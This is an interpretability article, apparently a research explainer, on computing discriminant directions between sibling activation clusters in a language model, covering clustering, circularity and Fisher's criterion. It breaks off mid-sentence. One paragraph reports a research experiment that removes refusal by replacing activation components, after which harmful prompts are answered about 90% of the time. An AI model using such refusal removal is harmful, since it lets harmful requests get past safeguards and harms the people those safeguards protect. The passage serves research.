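# Linear discriminant directions between sibling token clusters in transformers

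## Token activations, clusters and directions

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector many times before predicting the next token. Vectors that arise in similar circumstances tend to lie close together, so a large sample of them forms clusters. Clustering methods can arrange these in a tree, where large clusters split into smaller ones and two clusters with the same parent are siblings. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates two clusters relative to the spread within each. Applied to siblings, it may show what distinguishes one from the other. No single paper appears to describe the whole procedure, but researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have worked on its parts separately.

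The post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* reports two sibling clusters among one model's noun vectors, labelled "objects" and "spaces". Suppose that "spoon" typically falls in the first and "kitchen" in the second. What distinguishes the two clusters in the model's representations?

### One token through a transformer

The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Before the model processes a sentence such as "She left the spoon in the kitchen", a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the vocabulary at 151,643 regular entries. If "spoon" is one of these entries, the model looks up its embedding, a vector of 3,584 numbers fixed during training. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024)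 gives this width for the 7B coding model, which has the same architecture.

From here on the token has what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call a residual stream: a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the present one, so the vector at "spoon" can come to carry something about "left". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then computes something further from the present token's vector alone. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

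h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h_0 is the embedding. After layer 20, then, the vector is the embedding plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. (A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.) Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. After the last of them the model rescales the vector and takes its dot product with an unembedding vector for each vocabulary entry. The results are the next-token scores, or logits, which a final function turns into probabilities. At "spoon" the high logits should go to words that could follow, such as "in", and not to "spoon" itself.

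An activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at a stated layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, which is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

"Spoon" the vocabulary entry and "spoon" the fourth word of that sentence are different objects. The entry has an embedding vector and an unembedding vector, both the same in every text. The token occurrence, one token at one place in one text, has a different activation at every layer, and each activation depends on the text before the token. In the clustering post, for example, occurrences of "in" fell into several clusters. One held occurrences after a verb, another held occurrences in medical contexts, and a third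 held occurrences at the start of a sentence. Clusters of activations therefore contain occurrences, so "spoon is in the objects cluster" can only mean that most occurrences of "spoon" fall in that cluster.

A vocabulary entry's embedding and unembedding vectors are not interchangeable either. Elhage and colleagues observe that a model with no layers, which only embeds a token and then unembeds it, can at best predict which token tends to come next, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The unembedding is therefore not the inverse of the embedding. Smaller Qwen2.5 models use one table of vectors for both, but the 7B model has two. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise places context vectors and unembedding vectors in separate spaces, and uses a matrix to map them into a common space. Interpreting a direction by listing the vocabulary entries nearest to it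 means comparing these different kinds of vectors.

### Clouds of points

If activations had two numbers each instead of 3,584, every token occurrence would be a dot on a sheet of paper. A cluster is a group of dots that lie closer to one another than to the rest. The object nouns form one cluster, and the space nouns form another next to it. The mean of a cluster is the average of each coordinate over its dots. The mean difference, δ, is the arrow from the mean of the space nouns to the mean of the object nouns. Covariance describes the shape of a cluster, meaning how far the dots spread along each axis and whether dots that are high on one axis tend to be high on the other. A round cluster spreads equally in all directions, while a cigar-shaped one spreads far along its length and very little across it.

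The projection of a dot onto a line is the point where a perpendicular from the dot meets the line. Its position along the line is the dot product w·h, where w is an arrow of length one along the line and h is the dot. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A drawing on paper is misleading here, because two random arrows in 3,584 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

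A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It learns weights w and an offset b, and predicts "object" when w·h + b is above zero, where h is the activation. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line between the clusters. LDA also gives a weight vector w, but computes it from the cluster means and the covariance.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 447 papers that used the term in 2025, not all with the same meaning. The strong version is that all the features a network uses lie along directions. Researchers have weakened the case for it by finding transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak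 version is that at least some features lie along directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample may be a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim name the model, layer, feature and data it applies to. For the nouns, these would be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 20, object versus space, and the sample of text from which the clusters came.

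The hypothesis requires more than linear separability. Two groups are linearly separable if some hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line, has one group on each side. This is easy to satisfy in 3,584 dimensions, where a hyperplane can split any 3,585 points in general position into two groups, however they are labelled. Sibling clusters produced by a k-means split are separable by construction, because k-means assigns each point to the nearest of several means, and the points equally far from two means form a hyperplane.

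Linear representation is a claim about how activations are built. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), names two properties: features combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a feature means a longer vector. He notes that a feature can have both properties and still occupy several dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the additive part as

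h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the value of feature i for the text and a_i its representation vector. They treat it as a further claim that a linear probe can recover the values, in other words that for each feature there is a probe vector b_i with b_i·h ≈ z_i. The second claim is the more expensive one. If at most k of the m features are present at once, a non-linear decoder can manage with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, whereas a linear one needs roughly k², leaving logarithmic factors aside.

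A feature's representation vector and its probe vector can point in different directions. Suppose that being an object adds (1, 0) to a noun's activation and being plural adds (1, 1). Then "spoon" is at (1, 0), "spoons" at (2, 1), "room" at (0, 0) and "rooms" at (1, 1). Projecting onto the object feature's representation vector, (1, 0), gives 1 for both "spoon" and "rooms", so it does not separate objects from spaces. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 1 for both object words and 0 for both space words. If objects and spaces are plural equally often, the difference between the cluster means is also (1, 0). LDA gives less weight to directions in which tokens vary within each cluster, here the plural direction, and this moves its result from (1, 0) towards (1, −1).

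Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a displacement and a probe are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If one axis of the space is stretched to double its length, the mean difference doubles along that axis, but the probe's weight there must halve to keep its readings the same. The cosine between the two therefore depends on a choice of scale that the hypothesis does not specify.

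Some definitions also require an effect on the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* adopts one from Park and colleagues, in which adding a concept's vector must leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged, a condition called causal selectivity. The theorems behind this definition cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, so they do not apply to a direction at layer 20. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) states that there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning in their internal spaces. Each interpretation of a direction between two noun clusters therefore needs its own evidence.

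### Three claims behind the word "feature"

Someone who calls the direction between objects and spaces a feature may be claiming any of the following:

1. The direction separates the clusters. Object occurrences project high on it and space occurrences low, including occurrences that played no part in finding it.
2. People can name what the direction tracks, and the name predicts which new occurrences will project high.
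3. The model uses the direction, so that moving an activation along it changes the output in the way the name would lead one to expect.

Definitions of a feature differ in how much of this they require. For Garg and colleagues, a feature is a function of the text, such as whether it is about dogs, and can exist without any model. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* defines it as a function of a layer's activations with some qualitative meaning, and does not require the model to use it. In *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, "feature" in practice means a salient property of the input whose representation one can manipulate to change behaviour sensibly. The clustering post requires a direction tied to a property that is both interpretable to people and useful to the model. This last standard suits the nouns, since the question was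 what distinguishes objects from spaces for the model.

A direction can easily separate two clusters without tracking the property it is named for, or without the model using it. Space nouns often follow "in" or "into", and attention can carry a trace of the preposition into the noun's activation. A direction might separate the clusters by that trace alone. Someone reading the occurrences with the most extreme projections would see "kitchen", "garden" and "hall", name the direction "spaces", and be wrong about what it tracks. The trace might also have no effect on later layers. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can show, from its use, which can only be shown by intervening on the activation.

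### Why the contrast is a sibling

One could instead compare objects with all other text. The trouble is that most of the resulting difference would not be about objects. Let p be the target cluster's share of its parent's occurrences. Since the parent's mean is the weighted average of its two children,

target mean − mean of all text = (parent mean − mean of all text) + (1 − p)δ

The bracketed term contains whatever distinguishes physical nouns from verbs, punctuation and code. Only the δ term distinguishes objects from spaces. If the bracketed term is orthogonal to δ and three times as long, the overall difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with δ and is mostly a direction for physical nouns. Subtracting the sibling's mean removes the shared bracketed term exactly.

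The case for siblings relies more on this arithmetic than on published tests, which have mostly used easier contrasts. In *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a language model acting as judge had to tell twenty snippets from one cluster from twenty snippets drawn from twenty other clusters. It succeeded about 97% of the time, and was already close to perfect with only 64 clusters in total. This test was too easy to show much about objects and spaces in particular. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) comes closer to testing siblings, because its judge had to distinguish clusters belonging to the same neuron. For k-means clusters, the judge was 93% accurate when it was given their activations directly, but 76% accurate when it was given only the combined activations of the four other neurons closest to a cluster.

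The choice of contrast can determine whether a linear direction is found. Lee and colleagues describe work on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at the model's fourth layer. This result doesn't show that siblings are the best labels to contrast. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) support local comparisons in *From Directions to Regions*. They object to the search for single global directions and model activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own covariance. Their objection also applies to LDA to some extent, since even two neighbouring regions may differ in more ways than one direction can express.

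A direction that contrasts sibling clusters depends on which sibling is used. If the clustering had paired objects with, say, "substances" instead of spaces, the direction would have been different even if every object activation had stayed the same. The direction alone also can't show whether the model marks objects as objects or only marks spaces and leaves objects unmarked, because both would produce the same difference.

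## Forming the target cluster and choosing its sibling

A researcher can form a target cluster and its sibling by writing two lists of words, by splitting activations repeatedly with k-means, or by looking for dense regions of activation space. "Sibling" means something different in each case, so the discriminant directions can differ even when the target cluster contains nearly the same occurrences. A person using word lists assigns occurrences without seeing their activations, whereas a clustering algorithm assigns them by their activations and so partly creates the gap between the two clusters.

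### Labelled word lists

Suppose a researcher lists object nouns ("spoon", "hammer", "lamp") and space nouns ("kitchen", "garden", "hall"), runs a large body of text through the model, and records the layer-20 activation at every occurrence of a listed word. The object occurrences form the target cluster and the space occurrences its sibling. Both terms are loose, since the activations from one list need not lie close together and the sibling is whichever group the researcher compares with the target. For siblings that share a parent concept, the researcher can use a taxonomy such as WordNet, which arranges English words by meaning.

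*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes two ways to build such a contrast, both of which need a second group. The data-driven way takes the mean last-token activation over prompts from each of two conditions and subtracts one mean from the other. The hand-picked way uses the unembedding matrix, whose row for a token is the direction that raises that token's logit. It contrasts a set of tokens to promote with a second set, for instance cautious openers like "Unfortunately" with confident ones like "The". Because the hand-picked direction comes from vocabulary entries alone, it can't reflect how a word's activation changes with its context.

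The advantage of word lists is that the labels come from outside the model. Someone can label "spoon" an object without looking at its activation, so the labelling doesn't force the two groups apart, and any separation is a finding. However, some words are ambiguous; "Hall", for example, is also a surname. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own activation. The last is the natural one to use, because attention can by then have brought in information from the earlier pieces. With only twenty words on each side, a direction may separate the lists by fitting individual words such as "kitchen" and "garden". Testing it on words from neither list would reveal this, but testing it on further occurrences of the same words would not. Lists also contain only the distinctions that somebody thought of beforehand, which is the main reason to try clustering.

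### Recursive k-means

K-means divides a sample into k clusters so that points lie close to the mean, or centroid, of their own cluster. It tries to minimise

Σ_k Σ_(i in cluster k) ‖x_i − m_k‖²

where x_i is a point and m_k the centroid of cluster k. As Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, explain, finding the best possible division is usually out of reach, and a common substitute is Lloyd's algorithm. It picks k points at random as the first centroids and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then recomputes the centroids, reassigns the points, and repeats until no assignment changes. The result is a local optimum, which another random start may not reproduce.

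Starting from a single cluster, repeatedly splitting each cluster with k-means (k = 2) gives a tree. Each cluster produced by a split has exactly one sibling, the other cluster from that split. The sibling is not necessarily the cluster nearest the target, because an early split may have separated the target from a closer cluster.

The clustering post of September 2026, which supplied the objects and spaces, built its tree this way. It was inspired by Jeffrey Elman, who in 1990 trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word and then clustered its activations hierarchically. The clustering separated nouns from verbs, then divided nouns into animate and inanimate and verbs by whether they take a direct object, although the network was never given these categories.

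For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the data were 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The procedure dropped documents shorter than 512 tokens, truncated the rest at that length, left out the first position, and recorded the activations after layer 20, nearly 25 million in all. It subtracted the overall mean μ from each activation and rescaled the result to length one:

x = (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

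The clustering was trained on a random sample of one million of these vectors. Ordinary k-means first divided them into 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting each cluster in two then gave 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 clusters. Each of the 25 million activations was assigned to the nearest of the 2,048 final centroids, which also determined its cluster at every higher level of the tree.

Cluster 14 of the original 64 held nouns. Its first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones. The physical half then split into spaces and objects, and the other half into groups and concepts. Objects and spaces are therefore siblings, and objects and groups are cousins. Someone chose these names after the clustering, by reading examples. At this depth, there are 256 clusters with about 3,900 training activations each on average. At the deepest level, the average is about 490, which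 makes a covariance difficult to estimate because each activation has 3,584 coordinates.

Other parts of the tree made less sense. When the verb cluster split in two, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides, and the post found no meaningful classes there. Elsewhere, one half could contain only occurrences of a single word. K-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, so the existence of a sibling is not evidence of a meaningful distinction. An LDA direction between the two verb clusters would still separate them well, but it might track the preceding word, the kind of document, or some mixture that has no name.

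### The judge test and the patching

The post tested its clusters in two ways. The first was the judge test, in which a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) recognised a cluster's snippets about 97% of the time. In the same test, the judge was right only about 79% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. With 500 trials for each configuration, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

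Unequal candidate pools might explain the difference, as the post itself suggests. In both cases the judge saw the twenty highest-ranked examples. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 activations, so the twenty were the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 features with about 39 candidates each, so the twenty were roughly half the pool and included weak examples. The imbalance persists lower in the tree, since even with 2,048 clusters each would have about 5,000 candidates. A fairer comparison would draw examples at random from each cluster's members or give both methods pools of the same size. The 97% describes a cluster's most typical members, not the occurrences near its boundary with a sibling.

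The second test was activation patching, which replaces an activation during a run and watches what happens to the output. At the last token of a prompt, the post replaced the activation h after layer 20 with

h′ = μ + ‖h − μ‖ · c/‖c‖

where c is a cluster's centroid. The new activation has the centroid's direction and the old one's distance from the overall mean. Later tokens can attend to the altered position, so one replacement can affect the whole continuation.

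The model normally continued a prompt ending in "import java" with packages from Java's own library. In the post, patching in the centroid of a cluster of "org" tokens from import statements made the model continue with packages beginning with "org", such as JBoss and JUnit. In the other example, the prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was". Patching in the centroid of a cluster of sentence-final full stops made the model produce a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

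These two examples are striking, but they come without a success rate or a comparison with other replacements of the same size. They also test centroids, not LDA directions. A patched centroid includes everything typical of the cluster. For "org", that means being part of code, following "import", and being that particular word. Patching the objects centroid into an occurrence of "kitchen" would likewise replace information about its grammar and context, as well as the information that it is a space. The test therefore supports the claim that activations near a centroid have a characteristic effect, but it does not show whether the difference between two siblings has one.

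### Density clustering

K-means assigns every point to a cluster. McInnes and Healy (2017) call this partitioning in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* and reserve "clustering" for methods that look for natural groups and may leave points out. Their method, a faster version of HDBSCAN\*, treats a cluster as a dense region surrounded by sparser ones.

HDBSCAN\* begins by changing the distances. The core distance κ(x) of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is small where points are dense. The mutual reachability distance between two points is the largest of three numbers:

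d(x, y) = max{κ(x), κ(y), ‖x − y‖}

If two activations are 1 apart but one of them has a core distance of 3, they count as 3 apart. This increases the distance between isolated points and all other points, so a few stray points are less likely to connect two clusters. The algorithm then links points in order of increasing distance, which produces a tree with single points at the bottom and the whole sample at the top.

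Most branchings in this tree separate only a point or two from a cluster. A condensed version of the tree removes these branchings by setting a minimum cluster size. Going down from the top, the algorithm raises the density that points need to stay connected. If a cluster breaks up and only one piece reaches the minimum size, that piece continues as the same cluster and the remaining points drop out. If two or more pieces reach it, McInnes and Healy call this a true split. A sibling here is another piece of the same true split, so a cluster has a sibling only where density dips between two sizeable groups. HDBSCAN\* might have reported no split for the verbs.

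The clustering algorithm may leave some physical nouns out of both objects and spaces, in which case the parent's mean is no longer the weighted average of its two children's means. Subtracting one sibling's mean from the other's still removes what they share. But the excluded points tend to lie in sparse regions, including the region between the siblings, so leaving them out makes the siblings look better separated than they are in the parent as a whole. In thousands of dimensions, a point's near and far neighbours tend to lie at similar distances, which makes density hard to estimate, and the algorithm may even leave most of the sample unclustered.

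HDBSCAN software normally returns a flat list of clusters, which can omit siblings. The usual selection rule gives each cluster a stability score, found by adding up the range of densities through which each of its points belongs to it. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes how the algorithm works up the tree, comparing each cluster's stability with the total for the clusters nested inside it. If physical nouns score 10 while objects and spaces score 4 and 5, the output contains physical nouns and neither sibling. Users can select the lowest clusters in the tree instead, but according to *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), these are not guaranteed to be stable and depend heavily on random fluctuations in density.

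It is better to read siblings from the condensed tree, which HDBSCAN builds in the fourth of the five steps described in its documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works*, before it selects flat clusters in the fifth. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) treats the full tree as its result, though its vectors represent whole documents. The default minimum cluster size, given as five points in the HDBSCAN documentation's *API Reference*, may be enough for exploring data but is far too small for estimating how a cluster spreads in 3,584 dimensions.

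### Regions without siblings

Some methods group activations without assigning the groups siblings. *How are activations in a transformer clustered together* proposes choosing one activation, finding those nearest to it, and looking for what the examples have in common. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) covers the whole activation space with such groups. The method centres and normalises activations and processes them one at a time. If an activation lies within a set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops once a full batch of 16,384 activations creates no new region, so the number of regions is not set in advance.

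The regions form a flat list. Each has an exemplar and a mean, either of which can serve as a direction, but the method doesn't compute a direction between a target and a sibling. For future work, Rumbelow suggests subtracting a region's nearest neighbours from its mean and interpreting the remainder. She also suggests grouping exemplars into a hierarchy.

Her experiment on refusal comes closest to a contrast between regions. She labelled a region harmful if it contained only harmful prompts and benign if it contained only benign ones. At a chosen layer, she replaced each activation's component in the space spanned by the harmful regions' means with the benign regions' average component. At layer 14, this raised the share of 32 harmful prompts that received a substantive answer from 0 to 0.88 in Gemma-2-2B-it and to 0.91 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the layers where the two kinds of prompt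 separated most cleanly, the share reached only 0.22 and 0.16. A contrast between regions can thus change behaviour, but the effect can be weaker where the prompts separate best. The experiment pools many regions on each side, does not account for the spread within them, and needs labels to choose the sides.

A region's mean can detect a concept well without any explicit contrast. On the AxBench benchmark, Rumbelow used labelled texts to pick one region for each of 500 concepts, then tested the choices on separate texts. A text with the concept scored higher than one without it 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.6% for directions computed from labelled examples as a difference of means. However, the task was to recognise whether a concept was present, which is easier than telling it from its closest relative.

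Rumbelow also measured how much the regions depend on the order in which the activations arrive. She rebuilt the dictionaries of regions using five different orders and matched regions by their means. The average cosine similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 for the most reliable fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 for the least reliable fifth. The best predictor of reliability combined how many members a region had with how closely they agreed.

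The difference between two neighbouring means is likely to be less stable across runs than the means themselves. For example, two means of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart. If one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its counterpart from another run, it has moved by 0.63, which is more than the whole difference. Some of that movement may be common to both neighbours and cancel out, but the only way to know is to rebuild the clusters and check.

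### How the direction depends on the sibling

The contrast can change the direction completely while the target stays exactly the same. Let three clusters have their means at A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 2), with the same round spread. When the spread is round, the LDA direction is simply the mean difference. With A as the target,

A against B: (0, 0) − (2, 0) = (−2, 0)

A against C: (0, 0) − (0, 2) = (0, −2)

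The two directions are orthogonal. The direction that separates A from B gives A and C the same average score, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If B and C are equally large and together serve as the contrast, the mean difference is (−1, −1), halfway between the other two mean differences.

The direction obtained from a tree may depend on the random initialization. If the clusters are equally large and compact, a first split into {A, B} and {C} scores the same on the k-means criterion as a split into {A, C} and {B}, but A's sibling is B in the first case and C in the second. Two runs on the same activations could therefore produce the same target cluster but orthogonal directions.

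An experiment by Rumbelow shows how this might look in a model. She gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "40 (blue) red" and clustered the activations at the last token. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. If the target is "(yellow) red", it differs from "(blue) red" in the bracketed colour and from "(yellow) blue" in the final colour. Rumbelow did not compute these two differences, but both would describe the target correctly.

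A tree built from coarse to fine would probably pair "(yellow) red" with "(blue) red", since the final colour divides the activations first. Rumbelow expects regions to split along progressively weaker features as the resolution increases. Siblings deep in a tree would then tend to differ in minor features, because earlier splits would have separated the major ones. For example, the distinction between objects and spaces may be less important to the model than the distinction between objects and abstract nouns one level up. Researchers can check how much the direction depends on the particular pair by also computing it against the cousins and reporting the cosine similarities.

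### Circularity

Because k-means siblings are separable by construction, a perfect separation in the space where the split took place is no discovery. (In the Qwen tree the guarantee covers only the million training vectors after normalisation. The final assignment to the nearest of 2,048 centroids gives objects and spaces a boundary made of many flat pieces, and rescaling back to raw activations can bend it, so LDA on raw activations might make some errors.)

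The separation can look large even when there are no groups. Suppose we cut a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at zero. The upper half has mean √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, so the means are 1.60 apart. Each half has variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 and standard deviation 0.60. The means are therefore 2.65 within-half standard deviations apart, and a threshold at zero classifies every point correctly. Two separate normal distributions whose means were 2.65 of their own standard deviations apart would overlap, with about 9% of each on the wrong side of the midpoint.

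In more dimensions, the cut also produces a direction. If the parent cluster is a single elongated cloud, k-means with k = 2 tends to cut it across its longest axis, and LDA then returns roughly that axis. If the cloud is round, no axis is longest, so the direction depends on the random initialization. Neither cloud contains two kinds of token, though people reading the examples at each end might well come up with names for two.

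Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) describes a simulation of 100 points in two dimensions with no real groups. The points were split into three clusters by hierarchical clustering, and a classical test was applied to the difference between two of the cluster means. Over 2,000 such data sets, the test gave significant results far too often. Chen and Witten found the same with k-means. They also point out that Seurat, a leading tool for analysing gene activity in single cells, compares clusters this way, with only a warning to interpret the results cautiously.

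Holding back part of the data only partly solves this problem. If the researcher clusters one half of the bell-curve sample and assigns the other half to the nearest centroid, the gap in that second half is again 1.60, because the assignment splits the new points at the same boundary. Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten show in simulations that the classical test still fails after such a split. Held-out data can reveal when a direction fits chance patterns in its training sample, a serious risk with 490 activations in 3,584 dimensions, but they can't establish that the clusters correspond to anything beyond the boundary that k-means drew. The held-out occurrences should also come from different documents, since those from the same document resemble one another.

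Outside labels address the question more directly. A person, a dictionary or a language model that sees only the text decides which held-out occurrences are objects and which are spaces. The researcher then checks whether the direction separates them, which its construction doesn't guarantee. The labelled test data has to stay out of every step of the construction, and this is easy to get wrong. In her refusal experiment, Rumbelow excluded the evaluation prompts from the region means but not from the data used for clustering and choosing the regions. She notes that this was "not a fully unseen test".

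Selective inference corrects the statistical test itself. Instead of asking how often chance would produce so large a difference between means, Gao and colleagues ask how often it would do so among data sets that lead to the same two clusters. They assume independent observations, each normally distributed around its own mean with a known variance σ² that is the same in every coordinate. Then they imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, holding everything else fixed, and record the set S of distances at which the algorithm would return the same clusters. For an observed distance d, the p-value is

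p = P(φ ≥ d, given that φ is in S)

where φ follows the distribution that the distance would have without any clustering, a chi distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate, multiplied by σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points in the clusters.

The correction can be very large. Suppose two clusters of ten points each lie in two dimensions, with σ = 1 and means 3.0 apart, and the algorithm would return them exactly when their means are more than 2.8 apart. The uncorrected p-value is exp(−3.0²/0.4), about 2 in 10 billion. Dividing it by exp(−2.8²/0.4) gives the corrected p-value, 0.055. Most of the apparent evidence came from the algorithm returning only clusters that lie well apart.

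Chen and Witten extend the method to k-means by also requiring that every intermediate assignment in Lloyd's algorithm stay the same. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) handles unknown σ, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) handles several pairs of clusters at once.

Activations fit these assumptions badly. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and activations spread much further in some directions than in others. A sibling pair deep in a tree also results from several successive splits, but the test accounts for only a single run of k-means. A small p-value would not prove that there are two groups, either. The model gives each observation its own mean, so the test would also reject the null hypothesis if nouns ranged smoothly from object-like to space-like. Such a gradient could still be worth finding,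 but the boundary between the siblings would be arbitrary.

A rougher check, which seems more practical for activations, is to draw artificial points from a single normal distribution with the parent cluster's mean and covariance, split them with the same algorithm, and fit LDA to the two halves. If objects and spaces are no further apart than these artificial siblings, the size of the gap is not evidence for two groups.

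### The same occurrences at every layer, or new clusters

The clusters so far come from one layer. To follow a distinction through the model, the researcher must either recluster at every layer or keep the membership from one layer and track the same token occurrences through the others.

Repeating the clustering at each layer shows how that layer arranges its activations. But the "objects" cluster at layer 20 may have no counterpart at layer 10, where the same occurrences might be spread over several clusters or paired with a different sibling. If the direction changes between layers, the cause may be a change in how the model represents objects or only a change in which tokens are in the two clusters. Clustering also produces separated groups at every layer, so comparing the size of the separation across layers is not very informative.

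We also have to match clusters from different layers. Rumbelow takes the prompt whose activation started a region in one dictionary, finds the region containing that prompt's activation in the other dictionary, and checks whether the same step in reverse returns to the original region. Between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, about 32% of Gemma's regions passed this test, averaged over all pairs of layers. Clusters may persist better from one layer to the next within a single model, but a counterpart can't be assumed.

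With fixed membership, the researcher forms the clusters once, for example at layer 20, and records the document and position of every occurrence in them. The researcher then recomputes the means, covariance and LDA direction from the same occurrences at every other layer, so any change comes from the activations. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) uses this design with two contrasting classes and measures at each layer how far apart their means are relative to the total spread within them. The paper stresses that this is not the ratio that LDA maximises. The measure ignores the direction of the spread, so two layers with equal values can differ in how separable the classes are.

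Keeping cluster membership fixed reduces the circularity at other layers but does not remove it. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, much of the separation at layer 20 carries over to layer 21. A curve may peak at layer 20 because the clusters were formed there. Repeating the analysis with clusters from another layer would show whether the peak moves to that layer. Word lists avoid the problem because they are not derived from any layer's activations.

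The fixed design can reveal separation that comes from context, as with the clusters for "in" after a verb and "in" in medical contexts. If both clusters contain only that vocabulary entry, every occurrence has the same embedding at layer 0, so their mean difference there is zero and no LDA direction exists. Any separation at layer 20 must then come from the text before the token. The objects and spaces clusters, by contrast, consist of different words, so their embeddings may already differ at layer 0.

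## Computing the direction at one layer

Once the researcher has sorted the occurrences into target and sibling clusters, the LDA direction at a layer is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two cluster means and Σ is the covariance within the clusters. Most of the difficulty is in estimating Σ, which for Qwen2.5-7B is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix with about 6.4 million distinct entries.

### Fisher's ratio

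The mean difference takes no account of how widely each cluster spreads along it. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the direction along which the means lie far apart relative to the spread. Let m_T and m_S be the mean activations of target and sibling, so that δ = m_T − m_S. If every activation h gets the score w·h, the average scores of the two clusters differ by w·δ, and the scores within a cluster have variance w·Σw. Fisher's ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster scatter is then

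J(w) = (w·δ)² / (w·Σw)

Doubling the length of w multiplies both parts by four, so J depends only on the direction. At the maximum the derivative with respect to w is zero. The numerator has derivative 2(w·δ)δ and the denominator 2Σw, and the quotient rule gives

Σw = [(w·Σw) / (w·δ)] δ

The expression in brackets is a single number, so Σw is a multiple of δ. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ shows that w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Putting this back into J gives its largest value:

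D² = δ·Σ⁻¹δ

D, the Mahalanobis distance, is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The derivation assumes only that Σ has an inverse, so the clusters can have any shape.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used an early form of this method in language-model research to separate true from false statements in Llama 2 models. Their "mass-mean probe" scores an activation by its dot product with the mean difference. A corrected version puts Σ⁻¹ between the two vectors, and Marks and Tegmark note that this makes it LDA. They explain the correction as whitening, which multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2) so that the clusters spread equally in all directions. In the whitened space, the mean difference is the best direction, and projecting onto it gives the same scores as w gives in the original space.

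### Two normal clusters

The same direction comes out of a question about probability, namely how much more likely an activation h is under the target's distribution than under the sibling's. Suppose both distributions are normal, with different means and the same Σ. The log density of each contains the term −½(h − m)·Σ⁻¹(h − m), where m is that cluster's mean. Subtracting the sibling's log density from the target's cancels h·Σ⁻¹h, because Σ is the same in both, and leaves

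log p_T(h) − log p_S(h) = w·h − w·(m_T + m_S)/2

with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Under these assumptions the score w·h contains everything in the activation that bears on which cluster it came from. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note the consequence that no other score, linear or not, separates two such clusters better. If the covariances differ, the quadratic term survives and the best boundary is curved. LDA still maximises Fisher's ratio then, but a curved boundary may classify more occurrences correctly.

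The threshold follows from the same formula. To make the fewest errors, assign h to the target when

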